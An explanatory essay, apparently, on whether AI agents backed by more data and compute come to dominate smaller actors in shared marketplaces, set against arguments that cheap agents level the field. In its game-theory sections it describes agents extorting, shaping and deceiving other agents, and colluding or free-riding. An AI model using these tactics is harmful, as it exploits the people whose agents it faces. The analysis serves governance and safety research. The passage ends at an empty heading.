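# Dominance by well-resourced AI agents in shared environments, and the protections possible for smaller actors

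## What it means for one AI agent to dominate a shared environment

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal on someone's behalf with some autonomy. It takes in its surroundings, makes a plan and carries out a multi-step task without waiting for instructions at each step. Companies and individuals use agents to buy, sell, negotiate and run computer systems, and some agents have far more data and computing power than others. Researchers in AI governance, economics and computer security study what happens to people whose agents meet better-resourced ones, and which rules or technical defences might protect them.

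AI agents will probably encounter one another more often as more people deploy them. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect adoption to keep growing with technical progress and publicity. They also expect agents that adapt while in use to have a competitive edge over systems that do not adapt or that wait for a human.

In an online marketplace for bicycle parts, a large retail chain might run 300 agents while forty small shops run one each. The agents set prices, answer customers and haggle over stock. The chain and the shops are the principals, the people or organisations the agents act for. The marketplace is a shared environment, a place where agents of different principals affect one another. They can do so without exchanging messages. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) defines multi-agent systems to include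 agents that interact only by changing the surroundings they share. For example, when the chain cuts a price or bids up an advertising slot, every shop's position changes. Other shared environments include a computing system in which agents queue for the same processors and a training process in which several organisations improve one model together.

The chain's data consists of ten years of sales records from its stores, which its agents learn from and consult. The chain also rents a great deal of compute, the processing capacity needed to train and run AI systems. A typical shop has a spreadsheet of past orders and a monthly subscription.

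### What data and compute buy

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) defines agentic inequality as disparities in power and outcomes that come from unequal access to AI agents, or from differences in the agents' quality and quantity.

Availability is whether a principal can use an agent at all. The agent must be legal and on sale, the infrastructure to run it must exist, and the principal must be able to afford it and operate it in a language they know. All forty shops meet these conditions.

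An agent's quality includes its intelligence, speed, reliability, access to outside tools and databases, and disposition. Disposition matters because an aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation but badly at a help desk. Sharp and colleagues think that intelligence and tool use probably matter most for inequality, because intelligence determines how hard a task the agent can manage, and an agent without tools can only advise. Two agents can be equal in one of these and unequal in the other. For example, a cheap new model might bring a shop's agent level with a chain's in reasoning while the chain keeps a private connection to the manufacturers' stock databases.

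Quantity is the number of agents a principal can run. Many agents can try many routes at once, which Sharp and colleagues liken to directing a workforce rather than holding a better tool. But very similar agents produce overlapping work, so 300 copies of one pricing agent may be worth much less than 300 times a single copy. A few modest but varied agents can sometimes beat one superior agent, so numbers can partly make up for quality.

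Data mainly affects an agent's quality. Training data shapes what the underlying model knows and how well it reasons, and private records give the agent information that rivals lack. Sharp and colleagues describe a loop in which proprietary data makes agents better, better agents attract customers, and those customers generate more data. Data also has a smaller effect on availability. For example, an agent trained on very little Finnish is not much use to a shopkeeper who speaks only Finnish.

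Compute affects all three dimensions. Few firms can afford to train a frontier model, so those firms largely decide who gets the strongest agents. Providers charge more for better reasoning and faster answers. Every additional agent uses processing capacity for as long as it runs, which is why the shops have one each. Even if a developer published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, a shop could download them for free and still lack the machines and engineers to run 300 copies.

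None of this determines the outcome by itself. A shopkeeper who knows the trade and checks the agent's work may get more from a basic subscription than an inattentive manager gets from a premium one.

### Who counts as a minority

People who worry about "smaller actors" or "minorities" in shared environments may mean actors that have few resources, are few in number, or have unusual data. The marketplace contains an example of each.

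An ordinary shop has few resources but is not otherwise in a minority, since thirty-nine others are in much the same position and have similar sales figures.

The chain is one principal against forty. If the marketplace's operator put an advertising rule to a vote, with one vote per principal, the chain could lose to businesses with a hundredth of its turnover. With one vote per agent, it would win by 300 to 40. Which side is the minority depends on whether we count principals or agents, and this causes much of the difficulty in deciding whom to protect.

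Another seller, a shop in the far north, sells studded winter tyres, and its sales peak in December, when everyone else's collapse. If the operator trained a shared forecasting model on the records of all forty-one sellers, this shop's accurate figures would look like errors or sabotage. The problem would remain even if the shop had a wealthy owner who voted with the majority on every rule, because its data would still put it in the minority. Cheaper compute, which would help the ordinary shop, would not solve this problem either.

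### A bargain in numbers

The game theory terms "surplus" and "payoff" help describe what a weaker party stands to lose. Suppose the chain also sells stock wholesale to the shops. It has a crate of brake pads that it could sell elsewhere for €60 and that a shop could resell for €100. The surplus, or total gain from the deal, is €40. At a price of €80, the two sides split the surplus evenly, and the shop's payoff, or what it ends up with, is a profit of €20.

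If an independent importer offers the same crate for €90, the shop can still make €10 when talks with the chain fail. The chain's deal now adds only €30 to what the two sides could get without it. Splitting that €30 surplus evenly puts the price at €75 and the shop's profit at €25. Without the importer, the shop makes only €20, even though its agent bargains just as well. Bargaining skill has a separate effect on the price. If a tougher agent for the chain took three-quarters of the surplus instead of half, the shop would make €17.50 with the importer around and €10 without.

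A best response is the action that gives an agent its highest payoff, given what the others are doing. Suppose a shop pays €24 for a set of brake pads and the chain lists the set at €30. The shop could match that price, sell ten sets and make €60 in profit. It could instead charge €29, sell fourteen and make €70, or charge €33, sell only to its four loyal customers and make €36. Undercutting is the best response. If the chain drops its price to €26, matching earns the shop €20 and undercutting by a euro earns €14, so its best response is to charge its loyal customers €33 and still make €36. The chain can therefore in effect set the shop's price by changing its own.

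Working out a best response takes compute, which costs money. In a standard equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy. Schroeder de Witt points to a refinement by Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass, in which no player can gain by switching to a different algorithm once the cost of computation is subtracted from the payoff. If the analysis that reveals the €29 price costs a shop €12 and improves its result by only €10, the shop is right to skip it and keep matching. The chain can spread the cost of the same analysis over thousands of sales, so it plays better even though both are behaving rationally.

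### When an advantage becomes dominance

If the chain's agents outbargain a shop in nine deals out of ten, the chain has an advantage but does not necessarily dominate. Competition law and political philosophy each offer a test for dominance.

In European Union law, a firm is dominant when its economic strength lets it hold back effective competition, because it can act to an appreciable extent independently of its competitors, its customers and ultimately consumers. This definition comes from the 1978 *United Brands* judgment, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) restate it. Market share is the usual starting point. The Commission treats a share of 50% or more, held over a sustained period, as evidence of dominance in itself, barring exceptional circumstances, and considers dominance generally unlikely below 40%. It does not apply these figures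 mechanically, because a large share may not last in a fast-growing market with short innovation cycles, and a firm below 40% can still be dominant if customers depend on it or its rivals cannot expand.

Ease of entry matters as much. If newcomers can set up quickly, a firm that raises its prices will soon face new competitors. The European Commission lists advantages in data among the possible barriers to entry, and says that large, high-quality datasets and the computing power to analyse them are crucial to developing AI.

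The Commission also separates ordinary bargaining power from what it calls countervailing buyer power, the ability to switch quickly to another supplier, bring in a new one, or credibly threaten to do so. An agent that negotiates well gives a shop ordinary bargaining power, while being able to buy from the importer at short notice gives it some countervailing buyer power. Countervailing buyer power is less likely to exist where buyers are numerous and dispersed, as the forty shops are.

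Suppose the chain has 35% of sales, new shops open every month, and the importer still sells crates at €90. If the chain raises its price to €95, the shops buy from the importer instead, so the chain is strong but probably not dominant. Now suppose the importer has closed, the chain has held 55% of sales for five years, and newcomers have no sales history from which to build a comparable agent. When the chain asks €95 again, the shops pay, because they would rather make a profit of €5 than none. A finding of dominance is then likely, even though the chain's agents may be no more capable than before.

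A firm may lawfully become dominant through its own skill, but it may not abuse that position. The law treats a firm as either dominant or not, even though market power comes in degrees.

The philosophical test comes from Philip Pettit, a leading figure in the modern revival of republican political thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* quotes him as saying that people are free to the extent that nobody else has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". The standard illustration is a slave whose kindly master leaves him alone. The slave is still not free, because the master could interfere at any moment and answer to no one. Learning to read the master's moods does not make him freer. "Arbitrary" here means uncontrolled. On one account, power stops being arbitrary when effective rules known to everyone concerned reliably control it; on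 another, it does so when the people subject to it share in the control.

Go back to the market with the importer in it, where the chain was probably not dominant, and add one clause to the operator's contract: the chain may suspend any seller for "poor quality", with no reasons and no appeal. The chain has never used the clause. The shops' agents nonetheless learn to stay clear of the chain's favourite product lines, and the better they learn, the less trouble they have. By Pettit's test the chain dominates the shops all the same. A promise of restraint would change nothing, since republicans of this school, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), count only external checks. Published grounds for suspension and an independent appeal would reduce the domination. (A competition lawyer might reply that the clause shows dominance in a different market, the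 one for access to the platform. Defining the market is usually the first step in such a case, and a contested one.)

A chain with 55% of sales may also meet the legal test for dominance but have little uncontrolled power over anyone, because strict outside rules govern its prices and suspensions.

Critics object that Pettit's idea is too broad. A persuasive person has the capacity to talk a gullible one out of his savings, but most such people never do. If capacity alone were enough, every stronger agent would dominate every weaker one, and there would be no difference between advantage and dominance. Marilyn Friedman would count only actual or attempted interference, but that would exclude the chain with its unused clause. A better test is what an actor could do without risking a penalty. By that test, an agent able to deceive a shop has much less power than its ability suggests if the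 marketplace reliably detects and punishes deception.

The political theorist Keith Dowding has raised the related difficulty that some coalition of other people could always stop any one of us from doing something. For example, the forty shops could boycott the chain, which raises the question of whether they dominate it. The usual republican answer is that a collection of people does not dominate until it has solved the problem of acting together, or is about to. Software agents may reach that point early. The European Commission observes that algorithms can make tacit coordination easier, and that their growing use may lead to more findings of collective dominance, in which several firms hold a dominant position jointly. Such firms may have an agreement or other links, but tacit coordination can be enough. Forty agents built on the same model could perhaps become such a group without any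 of the shopkeepers intending it.

For agents in a shared environment, dominance can reasonably mean a lasting ability to set terms that others must accept, or to displace them. The most important conditions are that the ability lasts and that others have to accept the terms. The legal test adds that exits and new entrants matter, and Pettit's adds that checks on power matter even when nobody has yet used that power. The dominant position belongs to the principal, whether it runs one agent or 300.

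It is disputed whether gaps in data and compute tend to produce that kind of power. A better-resourced agent might use its lead for extortion or for opponent shaping, which means acting to steer how another learning agent changes its behaviour. But cheap agents might equally give forty shops the analysis and negotiation that only the chain could once afford.

It is also unclear how to protect smaller actors without exposing the environment to attack. Giving each seller one vote protects the shops, but the chain can get around this by registering two hundred fictitious sellers, which is called a Sybil attack. A filter that removes suspicious sales records may stop a saboteur, but it may also remove genuine records from the shop that sells studded tyres.

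## The view that unequal data and compute lead to dominance

People who expect well-resourced agents to dominate point first to delegation. A manager at a retail chain can write one instruction, such as "get every supplier below last year's price", and 300 agents will start work at once. Sharp and colleagues regard this as one of two features that set agents apart from earlier technologies. The other is that agents compete with each other directly. A shopkeeper with poor software used to bargain with a human buyer, who got tired and had other calls to make. When both sides delegate, the outcome may depend on whose agents are better and more numerous, and the agents may finish bargaining before either person has checked on them.

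Sharp and colleagues think the weaker side could come off worse in such negotiations. They also worry that companies' agents will use tricks that online sellers already employ, such as hinting at scarcity and hiding information, on a scale no human sales team could manage. People with few alternatives will probably rely on their agents most, so a poor agent or an outage will hurt them most.

Schroeder de Witt is more concerned with coercion, and defines exploitation as using an advantage in compute, data or trust to make other agents do burdensome work without fair compensation. When the forty-one sellers train a forecasting model together, the chain could skip its share of the training, hold back its ten years of records and still receive the finished model. Colluding agents could manipulate reputation scores, keep important information from outsiders, or form a bloc that controls most of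 the votes or the processor time.

This is a forecast, since Schroeder de Witt deliberately describes threats that the structure of multi-agent systems makes possible but that few people have yet seen in practice. Some of them do not require a gap in resources, since a shop with one cheap agent can skip its share of the training as easily as the chain can. The argument still needs a mechanism by which greater resources lead to dominance, and game theory provides some candidates.

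### When computing costs money

Standard game theory ignores how much computation a strategy requires. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) include it by having each player choose a program. A player's payoff depends on what all the programs do and on how much running time or memory they use, so the equilibrium also depends on these computing resources.

A simplified version of their main example shows the effect. An agent receives a large number that has an even chance of being prime, and it must either say whether the number is prime or decline to answer. A right answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and declining earns 1. Guessing earns 0 on average, so declining is better. The agent can also work out the answer, but the computation reduces its score. If the reduction is 2 points, the agent answers and keeps 8. If the reduction is 12, answering would leave it with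 −2, so it declines and takes 1. Working out the answer is worthwhile only if the reduction is less than 9.

Both agents behave rationally, and neither has done anything to the other, but one earns eight times as much. (In Halpern and Pass's original, a right answer earns $2, a wrong one costs $1,000 and declining earns $1. Only about 3% of odd numbers of the size they use are prime, but an agent that always answered "not prime" would still lose about $27 a time.)

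Cheaper computing narrows the gap even if one agent's costs remain six times the other's. If both costs fall to a tenth, to 0.2 and 1.2, both agents answer, and they keep 9.8 and 8.8. The difference between them drops from 7 to 1. In this example, a rival's computing power doesn't affect how hard it is to tell whether a number is prime. The case for dominance is much stronger in contests where the result depends on how an agent's computing compares with its rival's, such as a negotiation or a race between trading firms to place an order. Halpern and Pass's definition covers these contests, because a player's payoff may depend on everyone's computing costs, and a player may care only about running faster than somebody else.

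An agent must also decide whether to run a program before it knows how long the program will take or how good its answer will be. Halpern and Pass (2011) observe in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* that this decision requires beliefs about both. The chain can base those beliefs on thousands of earlier runs, whereas a shop may pay €12 for an analysis and only then discover that it was worth €10.

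An agent with more compute can also predict its opponents more easily. In rock-paper-scissors, the safe strategy is to choose at random. Halpern and Pass show that if choosing at random takes more computation than always playing the same move, the game has no equilibrium, because each player would rather avoid the extra computation but becomes easy to beat by doing so. In practice, people use sequences that only look random, which work if predicting them takes more computation than an opponent is willing to use. If a shop varies the dates of its discounts, the chain may be able to predict them even if the other thirty-nine shops can't.

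### Extortion in a repeated game

So far the chain has only played better. An extorter goes further and sets the terms.

Suppose the chain supplies a shop every week. The chain can send good or flawed stock, and the shop can pay on time or late. Each gains 3 if both behave well and 1 if both behave badly. If only one behaves badly, that side gains 5 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which behaving well is called cooperating and behaving badly is called defecting. In any single week, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Repetition makes cooperation possible because each side can respond to what the other did in earlier weeks.

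Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found that repetition makes extortion possible too. Their extorter looks only at the previous round and cooperates with a probability that depends on what happened in it. One such rule for the chain is to cooperate with probability

- 11/13 after a week in which both cooperated,
- 1/2 after a week in which only the chain cooperated,
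- 7/26 after a week in which only the chain defected,
- 0 after a week in which both defected.

To see what the rule does, let CC, CD, DC and DD stand for the shares of weeks, over a long run, that end in each outcome, with the chain's move first. There are two ways to count the weeks in which the chain cooperates. By outcome, they make up CC + CD of the total. By the rule, they make up 11/13 CC + 1/2 CD + 7/26 DC. Over a long run the two counts must agree. Subtracting the first from the second and multiplying by 26 gives

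−4 CC − 13 CD + 7 DC = 0.

Now take the chain's payoff minus 1, and subtract three times the shop's payoff minus 1. The result is −4 when both cooperate, −13 when only the chain cooperates, 7 when only the chain defects, and 0 when both defect. These are the same numbers as in the equation, so this quantity averages out at zero over the long run. In other words,

chain's average score − 1 = 3 × (shop's average score − 1).

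The derivation makes no assumption about the shop's strategy. However much the shop earns above 1, its payoff from mutual defection, the chain earns three times that amount above 1. This multiple of three is the extortion factor.

The shop can therefore raise its own score only by raising the chain's, and its best reply is to cooperate every week. CD and DD are then zero, which leaves 4 CC = 7 DC. Both sides cooperate in 7 weeks out of 11, and the chain cheats in the other 4. The chain's average score is 41/11 a week, and the shop's is 21/11.

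| What the shop does | Chain's average score | Shop's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cooperates at random, half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |

If both sides always cooperated, each would get 3 a week. Under extortion, the shop gets 1.09 less and the chain gets only 0.73 more, so their combined total is also lower.

Press and Dyson call a player "evolutionary" if it adjusts its strategy to improve its own score without considering how the opponent might react. Such a player's best response to extortion is to give in. A shop's agent that learned from experience would gradually move towards full cooperation because each step raised its score slightly.

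The connection to compute is less clear, because the rule consists of four probabilities and takes very little computation to follow. Press and Dyson also proved that a longer memory gives no advantage against a player who sticks to a rule of this kind. Suppose the shop's agent consults five years of dealings before each move, while the chain reacts only to last week's outcome. Someone could count how often the shop's agent cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes, then replace it with a simple agent that cooperates at those rates. Both average scores would stay the same, so the five years of records don't improve the shop's score.

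The extorter's power comes from sticking to a rule while the other side adapts. Dyson summed up the winning strategy as "go to lunch", according to the website Edge's *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"*. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (2013) notes that either side can impose a fixed relation between the scores. In principle, then, the shop could extort the chain, which counts against the view that dominance follows from resources.

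Memory matters more when both sides know which round is the last. A player can then gain by cooperating until the final round and defecting in it, but this requires keeping count. Halpern and Pass show that if using memory reduces a player's payoff enough, and future gains count for less than present ones, two players who copy each other's last move are in equilibrium. In their version, defecting in the last round adds 2 points to the defector's payoff. If each week's money is worth 10% less than the previous week's, those 2 points are worth about a quarter of a point at the start of a twenty-week contract. A shop that loses half a point by keeping count would therefore cooperate to the end, while a chain that loses a tenth of a point would defect in the last week.

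### Whether the victim has to give in

Press and Dyson acknowledge that an agent with a "theory of mind" about its opponent, one that understands what the extorter is doing, can do better than give in. They compare its situation to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing.

If the shop refuses and defects every week, it loses 0.91 a week and the chain loses 2.73. If the chain holds out for 50 weeks and then switches to plain cooperation, the shop then earns 1.09 a week more than it did under extortion and recovers its losses in 42 weeks. The shop loses less by refusing when the extortion factor is higher. At a factor of 10, a fully cooperative shop gets 1.31 a week, so it loses only 0.31 a week by refusing.

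Greater resources do make it easier to hold out. If the chain extorts all forty shops, it earns about 149 a week, and one shop's refusal costs the chain less than 2% of that but costs the shop nearly half its income. The chain also has a reason not to yield, because the other thirty-nine might copy a successful refusal. If all forty refused together, the chain would lose 73% of its earnings, but the shops would have to organise first.

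People often give in to extortion in laboratory experiments. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) describes experiments in which volunteers played against computer programs, some extortionate and some generous. Extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long and the volunteers knew that they faced a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation. Perhaps people see little point in punishing a program. If so, extortion could also succeed in markets where everyone knows the other side is a program.

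Extorters are also harder to discipline when they earn an extra reward for being more competitive, as *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019) found. Many marketplaces offer such a reward, for example by giving the best-performing seller the top place in search results.

Unequal splits can also arise without extortion. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (2021) points to the folk theorem, a much older result. Under this theorem, when players repeat a game like this one for long enough, many equilibria exist, and in most of them one player earns more than the other. Press and Dyson later found strategies that guarantee their user never gets the smaller share.

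Extortion does worse in a population where successful strategies spread. Two extorters who meet will eventually both defect in the same round, and after that neither ever cooperates again, so they get 1 each. An extorter does no better against tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. Copying keeps the two long-run averages equal, and the extorter's equation allows equal scores only at 1 each. Tit-for-tat players get 3 from each other, so a few extorters among many such players will die out. Among players who cooperate unconditionally, extorters would spread until they made up four-ninths of the population.

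Simulations with many strategies also favour players that can do more than extort. *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2018) tested 164 strategies in a model of evolution. Players with long memories outperformed many strategies that do well in two-player contests, so memory can help among many strategies even though it is useless against a single fixed rule. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in every kind of tournament.

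A machine learning search found a strategy that beats a wide range of rivals one-on-one and also does well in evolving populations. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* (2025) describes it as a form of reciprocity based on a memory of two rounds. Cooperation rose when the researchers introduced it into a mixed population.

These results are probably less reassuring for the shops than for a biologist. Extorters die out in the models because they meet other extorters and players that retaliate, and because low scorers disappear. But the chain may be the only extorter in its market, and it can survive many bad rounds with one shop that refuses to give in.

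### Learning to steer a learner

Press and Dyson found their extortion rules by algebra, for a game with two moves. Opponent shaping is the learned version. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, built an agent that discovers by trial and error how to change another agent's behaviour. In the basic set-up, its opponent is a "naive learner", which treats everyone else as a fixed part of its surroundings. Training goes as follows:

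1. Both agents start with random strategies and play an episode, which is one repeated prisoner's dilemma.
2. The naive learner shifts its strategy slightly in the direction that would have improved its own score.
3. The shaper looks at the strategies both sides have just used and picks its own strategy for the next episode.
4. The two agents go through 100 episodes in this way, and the shaper adds up its scores from all of them.
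5. The shaper adjusts its way of picking strategies so as to raise that total. The opponent then starts again from scratch, and a new run begins.

Because only the total counts, the shaper can learn to do worse in early episodes in order to do better in later ones. "Model-free" means the shaper needs no description of how the opponent learns. In a more complicated game, where two players collect coins on a grid, the shaper also could not see the opponent's strategy and had to rely on its past behaviour.

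In Lu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation scored −1 each and mutual defection −2 each, while a lone defector scored 0 and a lone cooperator −3. Two naive learners playing each other ended up defecting almost all the time and averaged −1.98. When a shaper played a naive learner, the shaper averaged −0.51 and the learner −2.14. The learner would have done better by always defecting, which never scores below −2. The shaper played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between extortion and outright defection. The learner changed its strategy in small steps, too slowly to keep up with these switches.

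Lu and colleagues then tried an opponent that could see the shaper's next strategy and play the best response. The shaper still averaged −0.71, and its behaviour came close to Press and Dyson's extortion. It also exploited LOLA, an earlier shaping method that calculates how the opponent will learn from the next step, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09.

The shaper could lose, however. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and a driver who swerves alone loses a little. LOLA tended to commit to driving straight after a single update, and it beat the shaper by 0.87 to −0.94. When Lu and colleagues let the shaper choose its opening strategy, it won by 0.5 to −1.5. An early commitment was evidently worth more than a clever way of learning. (Two LOLA agents crashed so often that they averaged about −86.)

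Two shapers also did well together after Lu and colleagues trained them on a schedule that gradually replaced naive opponents with other shapers. They mostly settled on tit-for-tat and averaged −1.01, almost as good as constant cooperation. These results are perhaps the best theoretical support for worrying about unequal agents, because the shapers exploited much less sophisticated opponents but cooperated with their equals. Lu and colleagues also remark that a victim could in principle overcome extortion by realising that the extorter can change its strategy, and punishing the extorter.

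Shaping takes a lot of practice. Lu and colleagues simulated 4,096 games at a time, and every run needed a fresh opponent. The chain cannot reset a real shop's agent after a failed experiment. But if the shops use a model that anyone can download or rent, the chain could rehearse on copies of it. It would need compute to run the rehearsals, and records of past dealings to make the copies behave like the shops' agents. Data and compute would then lead directly to dominance, though these experiments did not test anything close to a real market.

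*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) extended the idea to language models. Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a small open model with about two billion parameters, and each moved by producing a single letter. The ordinary player was given the rules and the outcome of the previous round, and its weights changed after every 20-round episode. The other player, the shaper, was also given a running tally of earlier outcomes. Its weights changed only after five episodes, so it learned from the combined effect of its moves across several of the opponent's updates.

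Two ordinary players ended up in mutual defection, earning 1 point a round each. A shaper earned 3.96, while its opponent earned 0.10. The shaper started cooperative, cut its cooperation sharply, held steady long enough to keep the opponent cooperating, and then slowly withdrew most of what remained. Opponents that started less cooperative needed more coaxing but ended up almost as badly off. In matching pennies, where one side's gain is the other's loss, two ordinary players roughly broke even, while a shaper won 0.99 a round.

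Both sides in the experiment had the same model, and the training ran on one graphics processor, so the result does not show that large models dominate small ones. The shaper's advantage came from learning over a longer horizon. Extra information was not enough, since an ordinary player given a summary of earlier rounds did not become a successful shaper. Garcia Segura and colleagues leave open whether small models are easier to shape and whether large ones are better at shaping. Their players could not talk, and a victim that can talk might threaten to retaliate or ask others for help.

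This kind of shaping works only on a victim that keeps learning from its encounters. A shop could protect itself by using an agent with fixed weights and no memory of past deals, but it would then lose the competitive edge that Hammond and colleagues expect adaptive agents to have.

Shaping does not always hurt the weaker side. Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's rewards in the prisoner's dilemma so that it earned the most from mutual cooperation, and the ordinary player's average reward rose from 1 to 2.86. In the stag hunt, a game in which both players do best if they trust each other, adding a shaper raised both players' average rewards from 1.30 to 3.96. A shop might welcome such guidance from a chain, but by Pettit's test the chain would still dominate it unless something outside the chain controlled how the chain used its influence.

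### The data feedback loop

A lead in data or compute matters much less if rivals can catch up in six months. The main argument that the lead will last is that more data improves a firm's agents, better agents attract more customers, and those customers supply more data. Sharp and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 paper by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, think smaller rivals may be unable to match this feedback loop. They add that large firms can use more agents to automate their own operations and innovate faster, which helps them even if their customers supply no useful data.

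The same loop can produce a modest advantage or a monopoly, depending on how much of the lead carries through each step. In an invented example, a 10% lead in data makes the chain's agent 3% better, which brings in 6% more customers, who add 4.8% more data. Each turn of the loop then adds about half as much as the one before, and the lead settles at about 19%. If the same 10% lead instead makes the agent 5% better, and that brings in 12.5% more customers and 12.5% more data, each turn adds more than the last, and the lead keeps growing until something else stops it.

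The loop can stall at any step. More data may stop improving the agent, since a tenth year of brake-pad sales probably adds little to the first nine. A firm that rents a closed model may not be able to fine-tune it on private data, so even the chain might gain less from its records than their volume suggests.

A better agent may also fail to attract customers. Sharp and colleagues think that where the gains from more expensive models taper off, a "good-enough" tier may suffice for most basic uses. The quality of a seller's agent would matter less to a customer buying a standard inner tube than to one who needs a rare part identified from a blurred photograph.

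The marketplace's operator, rather than the chain, may keep the new data on searches and sales. In that case the loop strengthens the operator, which might come to dominate both the chain and the shops. Sharp and colleagues describe the owners of platforms, cloud services and payment systems as gatekeepers, because an agent's value depends heavily on what it can connect to. Open standards and interoperability rules could reduce their power.

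Sharp and colleagues think that if capable agents become widely available and keep getting cheaper to run, barriers to entry could fall and a new firm could run operations that once required a large staff. They therefore do not treat concentration as inevitable.

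## The view that wide access to agents would level the field

The optimistic case is that personal agents could give individuals and small businesses much of the time and information they now lack when dealing with better-resourced parties. Someone who buys a house once in ten years deals with brokers and lenders who handle sales every day. A retail chain employs people to read supply contracts, while a shopkeeper may read them after closing time or not at all.

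Economists call the costs of using a market "transaction costs": learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, point out that agents may be able to do all of this very cheaply. An agent that drew on millions of earlier deals could, in their view, give an occasional buyer the negotiating power of a frequent one. It could also hold out longer, because it uses compute rather than a person's time. A tenant's agent might start negotiating a summer let more than a year ahead. Shahidi and colleagues think the case for agents is perhaps strongest in markets where firms profit from customers' mistakes, such as choosing a phone contract that doesn't fit how they use the phone.

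Transaction costs matter even more when many people have to act together. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbour could strike a private deal without regulation. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that agents could make such bargaining cheap enough for everyday use. In one of his examples, a factory proposes to increase its emissions, and the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition almost instantly and name a joint price for accepting the pollution.

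The shops could do something similar. Suppose again that the importer has closed and the chain charges €95 for a crate of brake pads, which leaves a shop €5 of profit. The importer would reopen for a joint order of thirty crates at €90 each, and every shop that joined would make €5 more. Nobody will bother if organising the order takes each shopkeeper an hour worth €20. But if their agents can arrange it for a few cents, the order goes ahead, and the shops gain the countervailing buyer power that dispersed buyers usually lack.

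A coalition would also help against extortion, since the chain loses little if one shop refuses to give in but most of its earnings if all forty refuse. But any shop could earn more by breaking the agreement. To deal with broken promises, Krier proposes automated escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have performed, along with reputation systems and, as a last resort, the courts. A competition authority might still object to forty sellers acting as one.

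Making bargaining easier doesn't remove differences in wealth. Krier accepts that a poor farmer might sell a rich factory the right to pollute for very little because the farmer needs cash. He would therefore leave some community decisions to a vote in which everyone counts equally.

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, expect agents to bring ordinary users the kind of help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. Agents might also weaken the platforms people now depend on, because an agent that can work across many services could make leaving one of them much easier. A shop whose agent could move its listings and order history to another marketplace in an afternoon would have less to fear from a clause that lets its current marketplace suspend sellers without giving reasons.

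Pattison and colleagues concede that better-resourced agents might dominate others, and that early evidence from negotiations points that way. But they consider it an open question whether this would be worse than existing inequalities, above all the power of online platforms over their users. The comparison is fair, since a shop without an agent already faces domination today. But it supports the optimists' case only if platforms admit outside agents, which many now refuse to do.

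### How quickly capability becomes cheap

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. For example, scoring 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than eighteen months later, a newer model scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

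A shop could notice the difference within a year. If the price of the €12 analysis that brought in only €10 fell 13-fold in that time, the analysis would cost 92 cents and be well worth buying.

The price decline slows as a capability gets older, from about 75-fold a year to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye also warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. A shopkeeper still has to spend time checking the analysis, and the value of that time doesn't fall with the price of AI. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower overall fall, of five- to tenfold a year, and attributes much of the progress on benchmarks to models that cost more to run. The price of last year's performance can therefore fall sharply while the best performance stays expensive.

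Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give a second measure of how fast capability spreads. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long these models took to match scores that proprietary models had reached earlier. On 3 December 2026 the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, so a shop could download a model about as capable as one the chain could rent at the start of September. Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

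Other estimates are similar, though the lag depends on the task. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average lag of about four months. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but the figure comes from the research group Epoch AI. By Mozilla's own analysis, open and closed models can both handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours. In cybersecurity the lag is longer, six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. A shop running a model on its own computer would be further behind, but perhaps not by much. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* put the best models that fit on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the frontier.

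A shopkeeper whose model is three months behind the newest may be at a serious disadvantage when negotiating with a chain that always rents the newest one, because the shop will still be three months behind next year. The lag hardly matters when the shopkeeper only wants help with a tax return.

Access to many agents will probably spread more slowly than access to good ones. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist, an upper bound that assumes they run on cheap models. That would be about one agent for every four people in the world, while the chain alone runs 300.

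### Where a guaranteed minimum would help

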